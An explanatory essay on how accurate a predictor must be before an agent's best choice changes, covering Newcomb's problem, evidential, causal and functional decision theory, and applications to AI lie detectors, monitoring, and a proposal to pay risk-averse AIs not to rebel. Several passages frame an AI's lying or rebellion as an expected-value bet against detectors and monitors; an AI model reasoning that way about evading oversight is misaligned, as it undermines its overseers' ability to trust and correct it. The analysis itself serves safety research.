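# How Accurately an AI Must Be Predicted Before Its Best Strategy Changes

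## What it means for a prediction to change the best choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. In the simplest problems, what the agent is unsure about does not depend on its choice, as when someone decides whether to pack an umbrella without knowing if it will rain. The problem is harder when the world contains a predictor, which here means anything whose output depends on what an agent will do or has done and which affects the agent's payoff. A predictor can be a human forecaster, a simulation, a lie detector or a piece of monitoring software. A predictor that does no better than chance gives the agent no reason to change its plans, but one that is almost always right may give it a very strong reason. In that case, the best choice must switch at some accuracy in between.

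### Newcomb's problem and the lie detector

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A person stands before two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor studied the person and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows all of this except the forecast.

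| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more whatever the forecast was, which looks like a conclusive reason to take both. But people who take both mostly find the opaque box empty, while people who take one mostly leave with a million dollars, and that looks like an equally conclusive reason to take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* identifies the essential feature as a correlation between an inferior act and a good state of the world that the act does nothing to bring about. One-boxing is inferior in the sense that it pays less whichever forecast was made.

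Nozick specified "enormous confidence" in the predictor's powers but gave no figure for its accuracy. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) uses a record of 90 percent to make calculation possible. Timing matters as much as accuracy. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) insists that the predictor must fill the boxes before the person starts to deliberate, because earlier thinking could influence the forecast by ordinary cause and effect. The person must then have ample time to think. Neal therefore rejects a proposal to build the predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, since that is too little time to deliberate.

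Suppose an AI system is answering a question while a lie detector runs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a common definition of lying: making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The detectors they tested score a message after the model has written it. One is a probe, a small classifier that scores the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it produces text) and averages the scores over the message. Another probe uses the activations from when the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. Another method gives the transcript, including the written reasoning, to a second language model, which rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the first model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

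The boxes and the detector share two features. Each produces an output, a forecast or a flag, that matches the agent's act more often than chance, and someone has tied a reward or a penalty to that output. If either feature is missing, the agent can ignore the predictor. For example, lying does not raise the expected penalty if nobody acts on the detector's flags, or if it flags lies and honest answers equally often.

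### Hit rates, false alarms and expected value

A detector can miss bad acts or flag good ones, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The hit rate, or true positive rate, is the share of bad acts that it flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good acts that it flags.

Cooney and colleagues supply a realistic pair. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a probe with a hit rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for a flag, and got a hit rate of 73.2% after correcting it. Rounded to whole answers, a detector with the corrected rates would sort 100 lies and 100 honest answers like this:

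| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 73 | 27 |
| 100 honest answers | 1 | 99 |

The hit rate is the share of lies that get flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest answers that do. An agent deciding whether to lie can use these rates to compare its chances of being flagged either way. An overseer looking at a flag needs to know how likely it is to mark a real lie, which also depends on how often the model lies. The same two rates describe Newcomb's predictor if a forecast of two-boxing counts as a flag. The hit rate is then the share of two-boxers who find the opaque box empty, and the false alarm rate is the share of one-boxers who do.

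To get from these rates to a choice, the agent needs the expected value of each act: the average of the act's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. (Philosophers usually write "expected utility", utility being a measure of whatever the agent cares about.) Suppose that a lie gains the model 10 points whether or not the detector catches it, and that a flag costs 20 points, deserved or not. With the detector in the table,

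- lying is worth 10 − 0.73 × 20 = −4.6 points
- honesty is worth 0 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.2 points

and honesty is the better choice. Swap in a weaker detector that catches 30% of lies, with the same false alarm rate, and lying is worth 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4 points. The stakes have not moved. The best choice has flipped because the predictor got worse.

These sums use a different probability of a flag for each act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of the mistake that can come from ignoring such differences. A student reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he should not study. He ignores the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. A model would make the same mistake if it reasoned that the detector will either flag its answer or not, and that lying leaves it 10 points better off in both cases. The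 two-boxer's argument has the same form, but decision theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether it is a mistake.

### Three decision theories

The cases differ because studying causes passing, while taking one box does not cause the million to be in it. Theories of choice differ on whether this matters.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news about outcomes if the agent performed it. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the box is full given that the agent takes only that box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, Neal calculates an expected value of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, as it would at any accuracy above 50.05%.

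Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If the probability that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This difference is the same for every p, so two-boxing is the better choice under CDT regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

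Sjölander (2026) explains the contrast in statistical terms in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. EDT evaluates an act by the average payoff among agents who choose it, whereas CDT uses the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone do it. In the box problem, people who choose to take one box are mostly rich. But if the organisers forced every participant to take one box after the predictor had filled the boxes, no empty box would become full, and everyone who had planned to take two would lose a thousand dollars.

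Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output is computed, including inside a predictor. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum even though neither influences the other. An FDT agent facing a predictor that has been right 99% of the time therefore takes only the opaque box, because that box is 99% likely to be full if the agent takes it alone and 99% likely to be empty if the agent takes both.

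EDT and FDT agents both take one box here, for different reasons, and philosophers still dispute whether they are right to. When the prediction is already made, its accuracy can change the best choice according to EDT or FDT, but not according to CDT.

### Prediction before the act, detection after it

The disagreement disappears when a lie detector scores a message that the model has just written, because the message causes the flag. When deciding whether to lie, CDT, EDT and FDT agents all count the 73% chance of being caught and arrive at −4.6 points. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the three theories agree when events correlate with the agent's act if and only if the act causes them. A lie-detecting probe would fail this condition if it responded partly to a model's general disposition to deceive, whatever the model said on this occasion. Some of the correlation between lies and flags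 would then come from the disposition, and a CDT agent would count only the extra risk that this particular lie brings.

AI developers now use predictors of both kinds, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists both. Monitoring detects misbehavior after it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, then uses a reviewing model and an investigating agent, and ends with human responders. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the forecasting method. Engineers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and use the results to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. The estimates inform decisions about safeguards and release.

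By the time the model is talking to the public, those decisions have already been made, just as the box has already been filled in Newcomb's problem. The match is loose, because OpenAI forecasts rates of misbehaviour over many conversations while Newcomb's predictor forecasts a single act, and because a released model can tell that its developer decided to release it. But the act comes last in both cases, and a CDT agent would not treat its present choice as affecting a forecast that engineers made months earlier. Inside the simulation, however, the model's reply is the evidence that goes into the forecast, so all three theories count the reply's effect.

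Timing alone does not determine which kind of case an agent is in. Suppose a monitor reads an agent's written reasoning and steps in before the agent acts. The monitor's output precedes the act, as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent's reasoning caused that output. Neal rules out this kind of influence by having the predictor fill the boxes first. A CDT agent can treat what it writes as affecting the monitor, but not its final act, which comes too late.

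### Best strategy, belief and behaviour

The question of how accurate a predictor must be before an agent acts differently runs together three things that can come apart.

The question of when the best strategy actually changes has an answer even if the agent has never heard of the predictor. The answer depends on the stakes, the predictor's true error rates and, where the prediction comes before the act, the choice of decision theory.

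An agent's best strategy can change without the agent believing that it has. In Sjölander's formalism, each agent applies its decision theory to a subjective model of the world, which may be wrong. Take the probe with the miscalibrated threshold, and suppose that a lie now gains 17 points and being flagged still loses 20. An AI that had read only the original report would put the hit rate at 96%, value lying at 17 − 0.96 × 20 = −2.2 points, and stay honest. At the corrected rate of 73%, lying is worth 2.4 points, so the AI's wrong estimate would benefit its overseers by keeping it honest.

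An agent can also know a predictor's published accuracy but doubt that it applies to their own case. Neal distinguishes the probability an outside observer would give to a correct prediction from the probability the participant would give, based on everything they know about themselves. Someone facing a 90% accurate predictor may suspect that they are among the 10% of people it misjudges, but this is much harder to believe if the predictor is 99.99% accurate.

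When behaviour actually changes is a separate question that only observation can answer. In a passage that Neal quotes, Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability 0.6. Neal thinks that many people would take one. EDT recommends one box at that accuracy and CDT recommends two, but neither recommendation settles what people would do. The same question arises for language models. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason, in the text they write before answering, about whether an evaluator will catch them misbehaving. Such a model is at least considering detection, but it may have no estimate of the hit rate. A model that training has made habitually honest may give the same answer whether the hit rate is 30% or 96%.

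## Calculating the break-even accuracy from the stakes

The model stood to gain 10 points from a lie and lose 20 if the lie was flagged, so its best choice changed somewhere between a detector that catches 30% of lies and one that catches 73%. We can calculate the exact point with simple algebra.

Call the gain from breaking the rule g and the cost of a flag L. Suppose the predictor has hit rate h and false alarm rate f. An agent that breaks the rule gains g and loses L with probability h. An agent that complies gains nothing and still loses L with probability f. So

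- breaking the rule is worth g − h × L
- complying is worth −f × L

and complying is worth more when (h − f) × L is greater than g. Dividing by L gives the condition

h − f > g/L

The left side is the predictor's discrimination, J, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 0 for a predictor that flags both acts equally often and 1 for a perfect one. The right side is the stake ratio, g/L, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts when J equals this ratio.

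In the example, the stake ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. The stronger detector, with its 1% false alarm rate, has a J of 0.72, well above this threshold, while the weaker one has a J of 0.29, which is below it. Multiplying both stakes by a thousand wouldn't change either result, since only their ratio matters.

The derivation assumes that the agent keeps g even when the predictor flags it, and that the agent loses the same amount from being flagged whether or not the flag is correct. Both assumptions hold in Newcomb's problem but not in the prisoner's dilemma or Parfit's hitchhiker, where the calculation needs a small change.

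### Newcomb's problem

Treat two-boxing as breaking the rule. It gains $1,000, and a forecast of two-boxing costs $1,000,000, so one-boxing pays when J exceeds 0.001. This is EDT's calculation. (For a CDT agent J is in effect zero, however good the predictor's record.)

If the predictor has the same accuracy R for one-boxers and two-boxers, then h is R, f is 1 − R, and J is 2R − 1. The condition becomes

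R > (1 + g/L)/2

which is 0.5005 for the usual prizes. A predictor that gets 5,006 forecasts right out of 10,000 is good enough.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave a break-even condition that doesn't require the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take the thousand and people who decline it. He averaged the two accuracies and showed that EDT recommends declining when the average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. That average equals (1 + J)/2, so his condition is equivalent to J > g/L. Lewis remarked that this is "not a very high standard of reliability", and that a very imperfect replica of the agent could meet it. He would have taken the thousand himself at any reliability, but he used the low threshold to show that the two ideas of rationality start to disagree almost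 as soon as the predictor does better than chance.

The threshold is this low because one prize is much larger than the other. Neal notes that some presentations reduce the ratio between the prizes from 1,000 to 100 or 10. At a ratio of 100, the predictor must be right more than 50.5% of the time, and at 10, more than 55%.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of the last case, with $1 in the clear box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent could choose any probability of one-boxing, and the predictor read that probability before making its forecast. The agent always took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55, and only the opaque box when it was above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, both choices and every mixture of them are worth $5.50 on average. The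 agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the simulation confirms that the program does the calculation correctly, but not that an agent would find the threshold from experience.

### How little information 0.5005 is

Information theory offers another way to see how weak a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5005 is. One bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If people one-box and two-box equally often, a forecast with accuracy R carries

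1 + R log₂ R + (1 − R) log₂ (1 − R)

bits about the person's choice. This comes to 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect forecast. At an accuracy of 90% it is about 0.53. At 0.5005 it is 0.00000072, so about 1.4 million such forecasts, each about a different person, would together carry a single bit.

The figure is so small because, near chance, information shrinks with the square of the predictor's edge. The formula there is close to 0.72 × J². In the two versions above, the required J falls from 0.1 with the $10 prize to 0.001 with the $1,000,000 prize. That is a factor of 100, so the required information falls by a factor of 10,000.

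An agent could hardly tell a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5005 from a coin flip. It would take about four million recorded forecasts for the difference from 0.5 to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. Any predictor whose skill is detectable in a track record of ordinary length is therefore far above the threshold for the standard prizes.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a similar player

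In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

Lewis argued that this is a pair of Newcomb problems in which each player serves as the other's predictor. If the players think alike, each one's choice indicates the other's, so neither has to forecast anything. In Lewis's version, each player can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other doesn't take the thousand, so the threshold is again 0.5005.

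The 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs require the players to be much more similar. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. If we again calculate as EDT does, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when 7p exceeds 5, so p must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

Fischer and Savranevski (2023) give the general rule in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*. The threshold is the gap between the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone (here 5 − 0), divided by the sum of that gap and the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection (here 3 − 1). This gives 5/7, or about 0.71. In a prisoner's dilemma the first gap is always larger than the second, so the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1. Cooperation is therefore never justified against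 an opponent who matches at random, but always is against one who is certain to match.

The same reasoning applies to a standard catalogue of 78 games in which two players have two choices each. The degree of similarity between the players can change a player's best choice only if the best choice when the other is certain to match differs from the best choice when the other is certain to do the opposite. The two differ for at least one player in 57 of the games.

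### Parfit's hitchhiker

The next case is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a person stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town for money that the person can pay only after arriving. The driver is good at reading faces and will leave behind anyone who seems unlikely to pay.

Suppose the rescue is worth V to the hitchhiker and the payment is c. Suppose also that the driver judges correctly with probability R, whether or not the hitchhiker will pay.

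- Committing to pay is worth R × (V − c), because the driver recognises the commitment with probability R and the hitchhiker then pays.
- Planning to keep the money is worth (1 − R) × V, because the hitchhiker gets a free ride only if the driver misjudges them.

Committing to pay is better when the driver's accuracy R exceeds V/(2V − c), where V is the value of the rescue and c is the payment. With a rescue worth $1,000,000 and a payment of $1,000, the threshold is 0.50025, which is half as far above chance as in Newcomb's problem with the same amounts. The threshold is lower because a committed hitchhiker pays the $1,000 only if the driver stops, which happens about half the time near the threshold, while a one-boxer always gives up the $1,000. A larger payment raises the threshold. If the payment were half the value of the rescue, the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of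 the time for committing to be better.

The threshold applies only to committing to pay, not to paying later. Once in town, the hitchhiker has been rescued and gains nothing by paying. A hitchhiker who knows they will reason this way on arrival can't sincerely commit in the desert, even if they want to.

### The cases side by side

The values in the table apply when the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. The last column shows how much information one forecast carries at the break-even point.

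| Case | Better act above the threshold | J must exceed | Accuracy must exceed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker: rescue $1,000,000, payment $1,000 | Commit to pay | 0.0005 | V/(2V − c) = 0.50025 | 0.00000018 |
| Newcomb's problem: $1,000 and $1,000,000 | Take one box | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.00000072 |
| Newcomb's problem: $1 and $10 | Take one box | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.0072 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: 5, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperate | 0.43 | 5/7 = 0.714 | 0.14 |
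| Lie detector: gain 10, penalty 20 | Be honest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Lie detector: gain 20 or more, penalty 20 | None | No value suffices | No value suffices | – |

### When no accuracy is enough

J cannot be greater than 1, so if g is at least as large as L, complying is not the better choice even when the predictor is perfect. A model that gains 30 points from a lie and loses 20 for a flag still comes out 10 points ahead if the detector catches every lie. Newcomb's problem has the same limit, since nobody would have a reason to leave the clear box behind if it also held a million dollars. Lewis notes in a footnote that when r is so high that the prediction isn't reliable enough to matter, every theory recommends taking the thousand.

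The required J can also be just below its limit. If a lie is worth 19 points and the penalty is 20, J must be above 0.95, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate must catch more than 96% of lies. An overseer may then find it easier to change the stakes than to improve the detector.

Taking back the gain when the detector flags a lie lowers the accuracy needed to make honesty the better choice. In the example of the 30-point lie, the penalty is 20 points, and the detector catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. If the model keeps its gain when flagged, lying is worth 30 − 0.73 × 20 = 15.4 points. If a flag cancels the gain, lying is worth 0.27 × 30 − 0.73 × 20 = −6.5 points, and honesty is better at −0.2 points. With this rule, some level of accuracy is always enough, however large the gain, as long as the penalty is above zero.

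### How attitudes to risk move the threshold

These calculations treat every dollar or point as equally valuable. For most people, a second million matters less than the first. An agent with such diminishing returns is risk-averse, meaning it will accept a smaller sure amount over a gamble with a higher average payoff. Lewis noted that diminishing value raises r, and therefore the threshold in Newcomb's problem. For example, if an agent with no other money values a sum by its square root, the break-even accuracy rises from 50.05% to about 50.8%.

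Stronger risk aversion can change the answer completely. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems safer by training them to be risk-averse about money and other resources. It recommends the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. This is called constant absolute risk aversion because the agent's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it gets richer. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works out an example with α at 0.01 per dollar. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to that agent, so it would take a sure $39 over the gamble, but not a sure $37.

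In Newcomb's problem, this agent gets 99.995% of the greatest possible utility from the first $1,000, which two-boxing guarantees and one-boxing puts at risk. Even by EDT's calculation, the agent should therefore take both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.995% of the time.

With a lie detector, risk aversion usually works the other way and favors honesty, because lying is the riskier choice. With the weak detector, which catches 30% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, a risk-neutral model should lie at the original stakes of 10 and 20 points. A model with α at 0.1 per point should be honest, because for it lying is equivalent to a certain loss of 0.70 points and honesty to a certain loss of 0.62.

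This help depends on false alarms being rare. The standard economic theory of crime predicts that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one (Rizzolli and Stanca, *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, 2012). The condition J > g/L also weights the two errors equally, since a one-point rise in the false alarm rate cancels a one-point rise in the hit rate. Rizzolli and Stanca show that when people are risk-averse, wrongful convictions reduce deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, and they found the same asymmetry in experiments where participants could steal from one another.

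This is because a penalty hurts more when no gain offsets it. For the model with α at 0.1, each percentage point of false alarms raises the required hit rate by about 2.7 points. With no false alarms, a detector needs to catch only 27% of lies to keep this model honest, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral one. But once the false alarm rate passes about 13%, the risk-averse model requires a higher hit rate than the risk-neutral one, because it also risks a penalty when it is honest.

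### An AI with much to gain or little to lose

Forethought's proposal concerns a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) that is deciding whether to rebel. Such an AI may have "little to lose". If its developers would shut it down or modify it as soon as it openly pursued its goals, a failed rebellion leaves it hardly worse off than obedience. L is then close to zero, and the stake ratio is enormous. The gain from a successful takeover could also be enormous.

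Forethought suggests paying the AI to cooperate, so that it has something to lose. For a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the payment would have to be more than half the universe. For an AI with α = 0.01, about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. This works because the AI's utility function has a ceiling, and $394 gives it 98% of the maximum utility.

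With the same numbers, risk aversion lowers the accuracy a monitor needs. Suppose a rebellion fails exactly when the monitor flags it, and that success would be worth a trillion dollars. If the risk-averse AI is offered $394 to cooperate, with a 51% chance of being paid, a monitor that catches half of all rebellions is enough to keep it cooperative. For the same offer to deter a risk-neutral AI, the monitor could miss no more than about one rebellion in five billion.

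Trust can also make up for weak detection. If the risk-averse AI were 90% sure of being paid, a monitor that caught only 15% of rebellions would be enough with a payment of about $290. No payment would be enough for an AI that thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than its payment is to arrive. Forethought accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs, and expects deals to work mainly with the less powerful ones that come before them.

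Too much risk aversion can make an AI prefer stealing to cooperating. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because it values $10 almost as much as any larger sum. Much weaker risk aversion can still be enough to secure cooperation. An AI with an α 10,000 times smaller is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation on the same odds.

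Developers may not be able to set α precisely. Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character with α at 0.01 and trained four open-weight models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. Training made the models substantially more risk-averse, but unevenly. On the main benchmark, the two Gemma models nearly matched copies that had the description in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. Across four kinds of reformatted question, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option at least 90% of the time on average. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested gambles close to its intended point of indifference, so 0.01 would be the wrong α to use when calculating that model's break-even accuracy.

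## Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A predictor's track record is usually a single number, the share of its forecasts that were right. That number can be high even when the predictor has no skill. Suppose that 95% of people take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is then right 95% of the time, but it also leaves the opaque box empty for everyone. Its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, so J is 0. An EDT agent therefore has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind, even though 95% is far above the 50.05% threshold.

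The philosopher Isaac Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, which he first published in 1975, argued that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution if all we know is that the predictor is usually right. If b is the share of people who two-box, the overall accuracy is

b × h + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

With b at 0.95, an overall accuracy of 95% is compatible with any J from 0 to about 0.95.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when comparing lie detectors. If a model lies in 1% of its answers, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The probe that catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers is right only 98.7% of the time, so it scores lower than a detector that catches no lies.

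Neal responds to Levi by requiring the predictor to be right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take both. J is then 2R − 1, so a single accuracy figure is informative again. Lewis's condition doesn't require equal accuracies, but Neal doubts that people would follow EDT's advice when the accuracies are very different. Suppose the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. J is 0.1, a hundred times the threshold. One-boxers have a 20% chance of getting the million and two-boxers have a 10% chance, so the expected payoff is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But one-boxers also give up a certain $1,000 and have an 80% chance of getting nothing, and Neal wonders whether EDT's supporters would really make that choice.

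### Accuracy given everything the agent knows

Separate rates for the two acts can still mislead a participant, because they are averages over many people. Neal therefore also requires that nothing the participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is right, given the act chosen. This probability, the conditional accuracy, has to equal R for both acts before a participant can use the predictor's record in an EDT calculation.

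Neal illustrates the difference with a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger that seems meant to mock two-boxers. An oracle who is right 99% of the time interviews a graduate student in philosophy and asks only about the student's occupation. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But the student knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty. Taking only that box would not have made it 99% likely to be full.

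Neal also shows how a predictor could do well using only demographic data. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a large group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a small group in which 55% would. One-boxers then make up 15% of the population.

Forecasting the majority choice in each group is more accurate for two-boxers than for one-boxers. The predictor can equalize the two accuracies by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It then predicts about 77.0% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers correctly, the highest equal accuracy these groups allow.

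| Forecasting method | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes for everyone | 0% | 100% | 85% | 0 |
| Majority choice in each group | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% | 0.63 |
| Equal accuracy | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% | 0.54 |

The equal-accuracy method is right less often than the method with no skill, yet it gives an EDT agent an overwhelming reason to take one box.

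To see where that reason comes from, take a participant who does not know which group they belong to. (This is plausible if the groups depend on something like brain volume or a gene variant.) Before choosing, they have a 20% chance of being in the small group. If they take one box, the chance rises to 73%, because 11 of every 15 one-boxers come from that group. If they take both, it falls to 11%. The box is certainly full for the small group and has a 13.9% chance of being full for the large one. So the probability of a full box is

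- 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770 after taking one box
- 0.106 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230 after taking both

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about $770,000 and two-boxing about $231,000. The choice is evidence about what is in the box only because it is evidence about the group.

### What happens when the agent knows its category

Now suppose the participant knows that they are in the large group, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of its members. The box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever they do. Their choice is no longer evidence about the box, because it was only evidence of which group they were in, and they already know that. Knowledge of the group is said to "screen off" the choice from the forecast.

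For this person, one-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. A member of the small group who knows the method can be sure of a full box, and gets $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. J is 0 for each of them, so under EDT, as under CDT, they should now take both boxes, even though the predictor's overall accuracy is still 77%.

Participants may also know their own group without knowing how the predictor treats it. Neal calculates the conditional accuracy they should assume when the predictor's stated accuracy is 70%, there are two groups, and they know nothing about how either group tends to choose. If the groups are equally large, it is exactly 70%. If 80% of people are in one group and 20% in the other, it is about 72% for members of the large group and 63% for members of the small one.

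Prior opinions about how the groups choose can have a much larger effect. In the most extreme of Neal's cases, a member of the small group should think the forecast is 77% likely to be right if they take one box, but only 29% likely if they take both. This makes J about 0.06, compared with 0.4 for a predictor that is 70% accurate. A J of 0.06 is still enough for EDT to recommend one box with the standard prizes, but not with prizes of $1 and $10, where J must exceed 0.1.

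Participants may also know things about themselves that the predictor can't observe. Suppose 20% of them have such a trait, like a headache that starts while they deliberate. Those participants could reasonably suspect that the predictor's record comes mostly from the other 80%. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor's conditional accuracy for them is 56% rather than 70%. Neal suggests that a predictor can limit such doubts by not revealing its categories, or by making them so narrow that a participant's unusual traits may be common within them.

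An agent that chooses at random can also know too much about its own choice for the overall accuracy figure to apply. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8, the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full, and therefore knows that the forecast will be right only if it ends up taking one box. Language models usually pick each word by a random draw, so an AI that knew its own probabilities could be in the same position.

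### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells used screening off to defend EDT against one of the best-known objections. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking, and nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, since abstaining can't remove the lesion. EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

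According to the tickle defence, EDT gives no such advice. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, Susan has had the bad news as soon as she notices the desire (the "tickle"). Whether she then smokes tells her nothing further. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let A be the act, C the common cause, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that C can affect the act only through T, so

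P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent who knows T can therefore treat A and C as independent. The act is no longer evidence for the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking. An agent may not feel a definite tickle, so Eells relied on a "metatickle", which is the agent's knowledge of what it believes and wants. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) quotes his conclusion that EDT gives correct advice to decision makers who appropriately monitor their own deliberation.

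In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leads to two-boxing at any accuracy. The reason, according to *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), is that an agent who knows her beliefs and desires knows everything the predictor could have used, and so knows the prediction. The paper objects that this dismisses the problem instead of solving it, because causal and evidential probabilities would then never differ.

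In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, an EDT agent's choice also depends on what it believes about its own disposition. An agent certain that it has a one-boxing disposition takes one box, because it gives two-boxing a probability of zero and so can't calculate what would follow from it. An agent certain that it has a two-boxing disposition takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Eells's defence as a way of pushing the probability the agent gives to being a one-boxer to zero.

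Eells has also faced the question of how an agent comes to know its beliefs and desires so completely. Khan examines an answer by the philosopher Simon Huttegger, in which the agent learns them by deliberating. The agent leans towards the act that currently looks better, treats that leaning as new evidence, and recalculates. In Newcomb's problem, this process always ends in two-boxing. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The process is less dependable in this problem, and Khan shows that its outcome can depend on exactly how the agent's self-knowledge builds up during deliberation.

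### Replies by Ahmed and Neal

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, accepts that a noticeable tickle would lead EDT and CDT to the same choice. But he thinks that anyone who can notice it isn't facing a real smoking lesion problem, so the case can't help us choose between the theories.

He rejects the tickle defence for the prisoner's dilemma. Two similar players may share not only inclinations but also a way of reasoning whose outcome neither can foresee. A player may know what she wants, and even which way she is leaning halfway through, without knowing what she will decide. She finds out only by deciding, and until then either decision would be evidence about what the other player does.

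Neal extends this point to the lesion itself. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. If smokers still get more cancer than non-smokers, the lesion must be affecting how people decide. Perhaps it makes them more likely to follow CDT. People in this version have no tickle to notice, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining.

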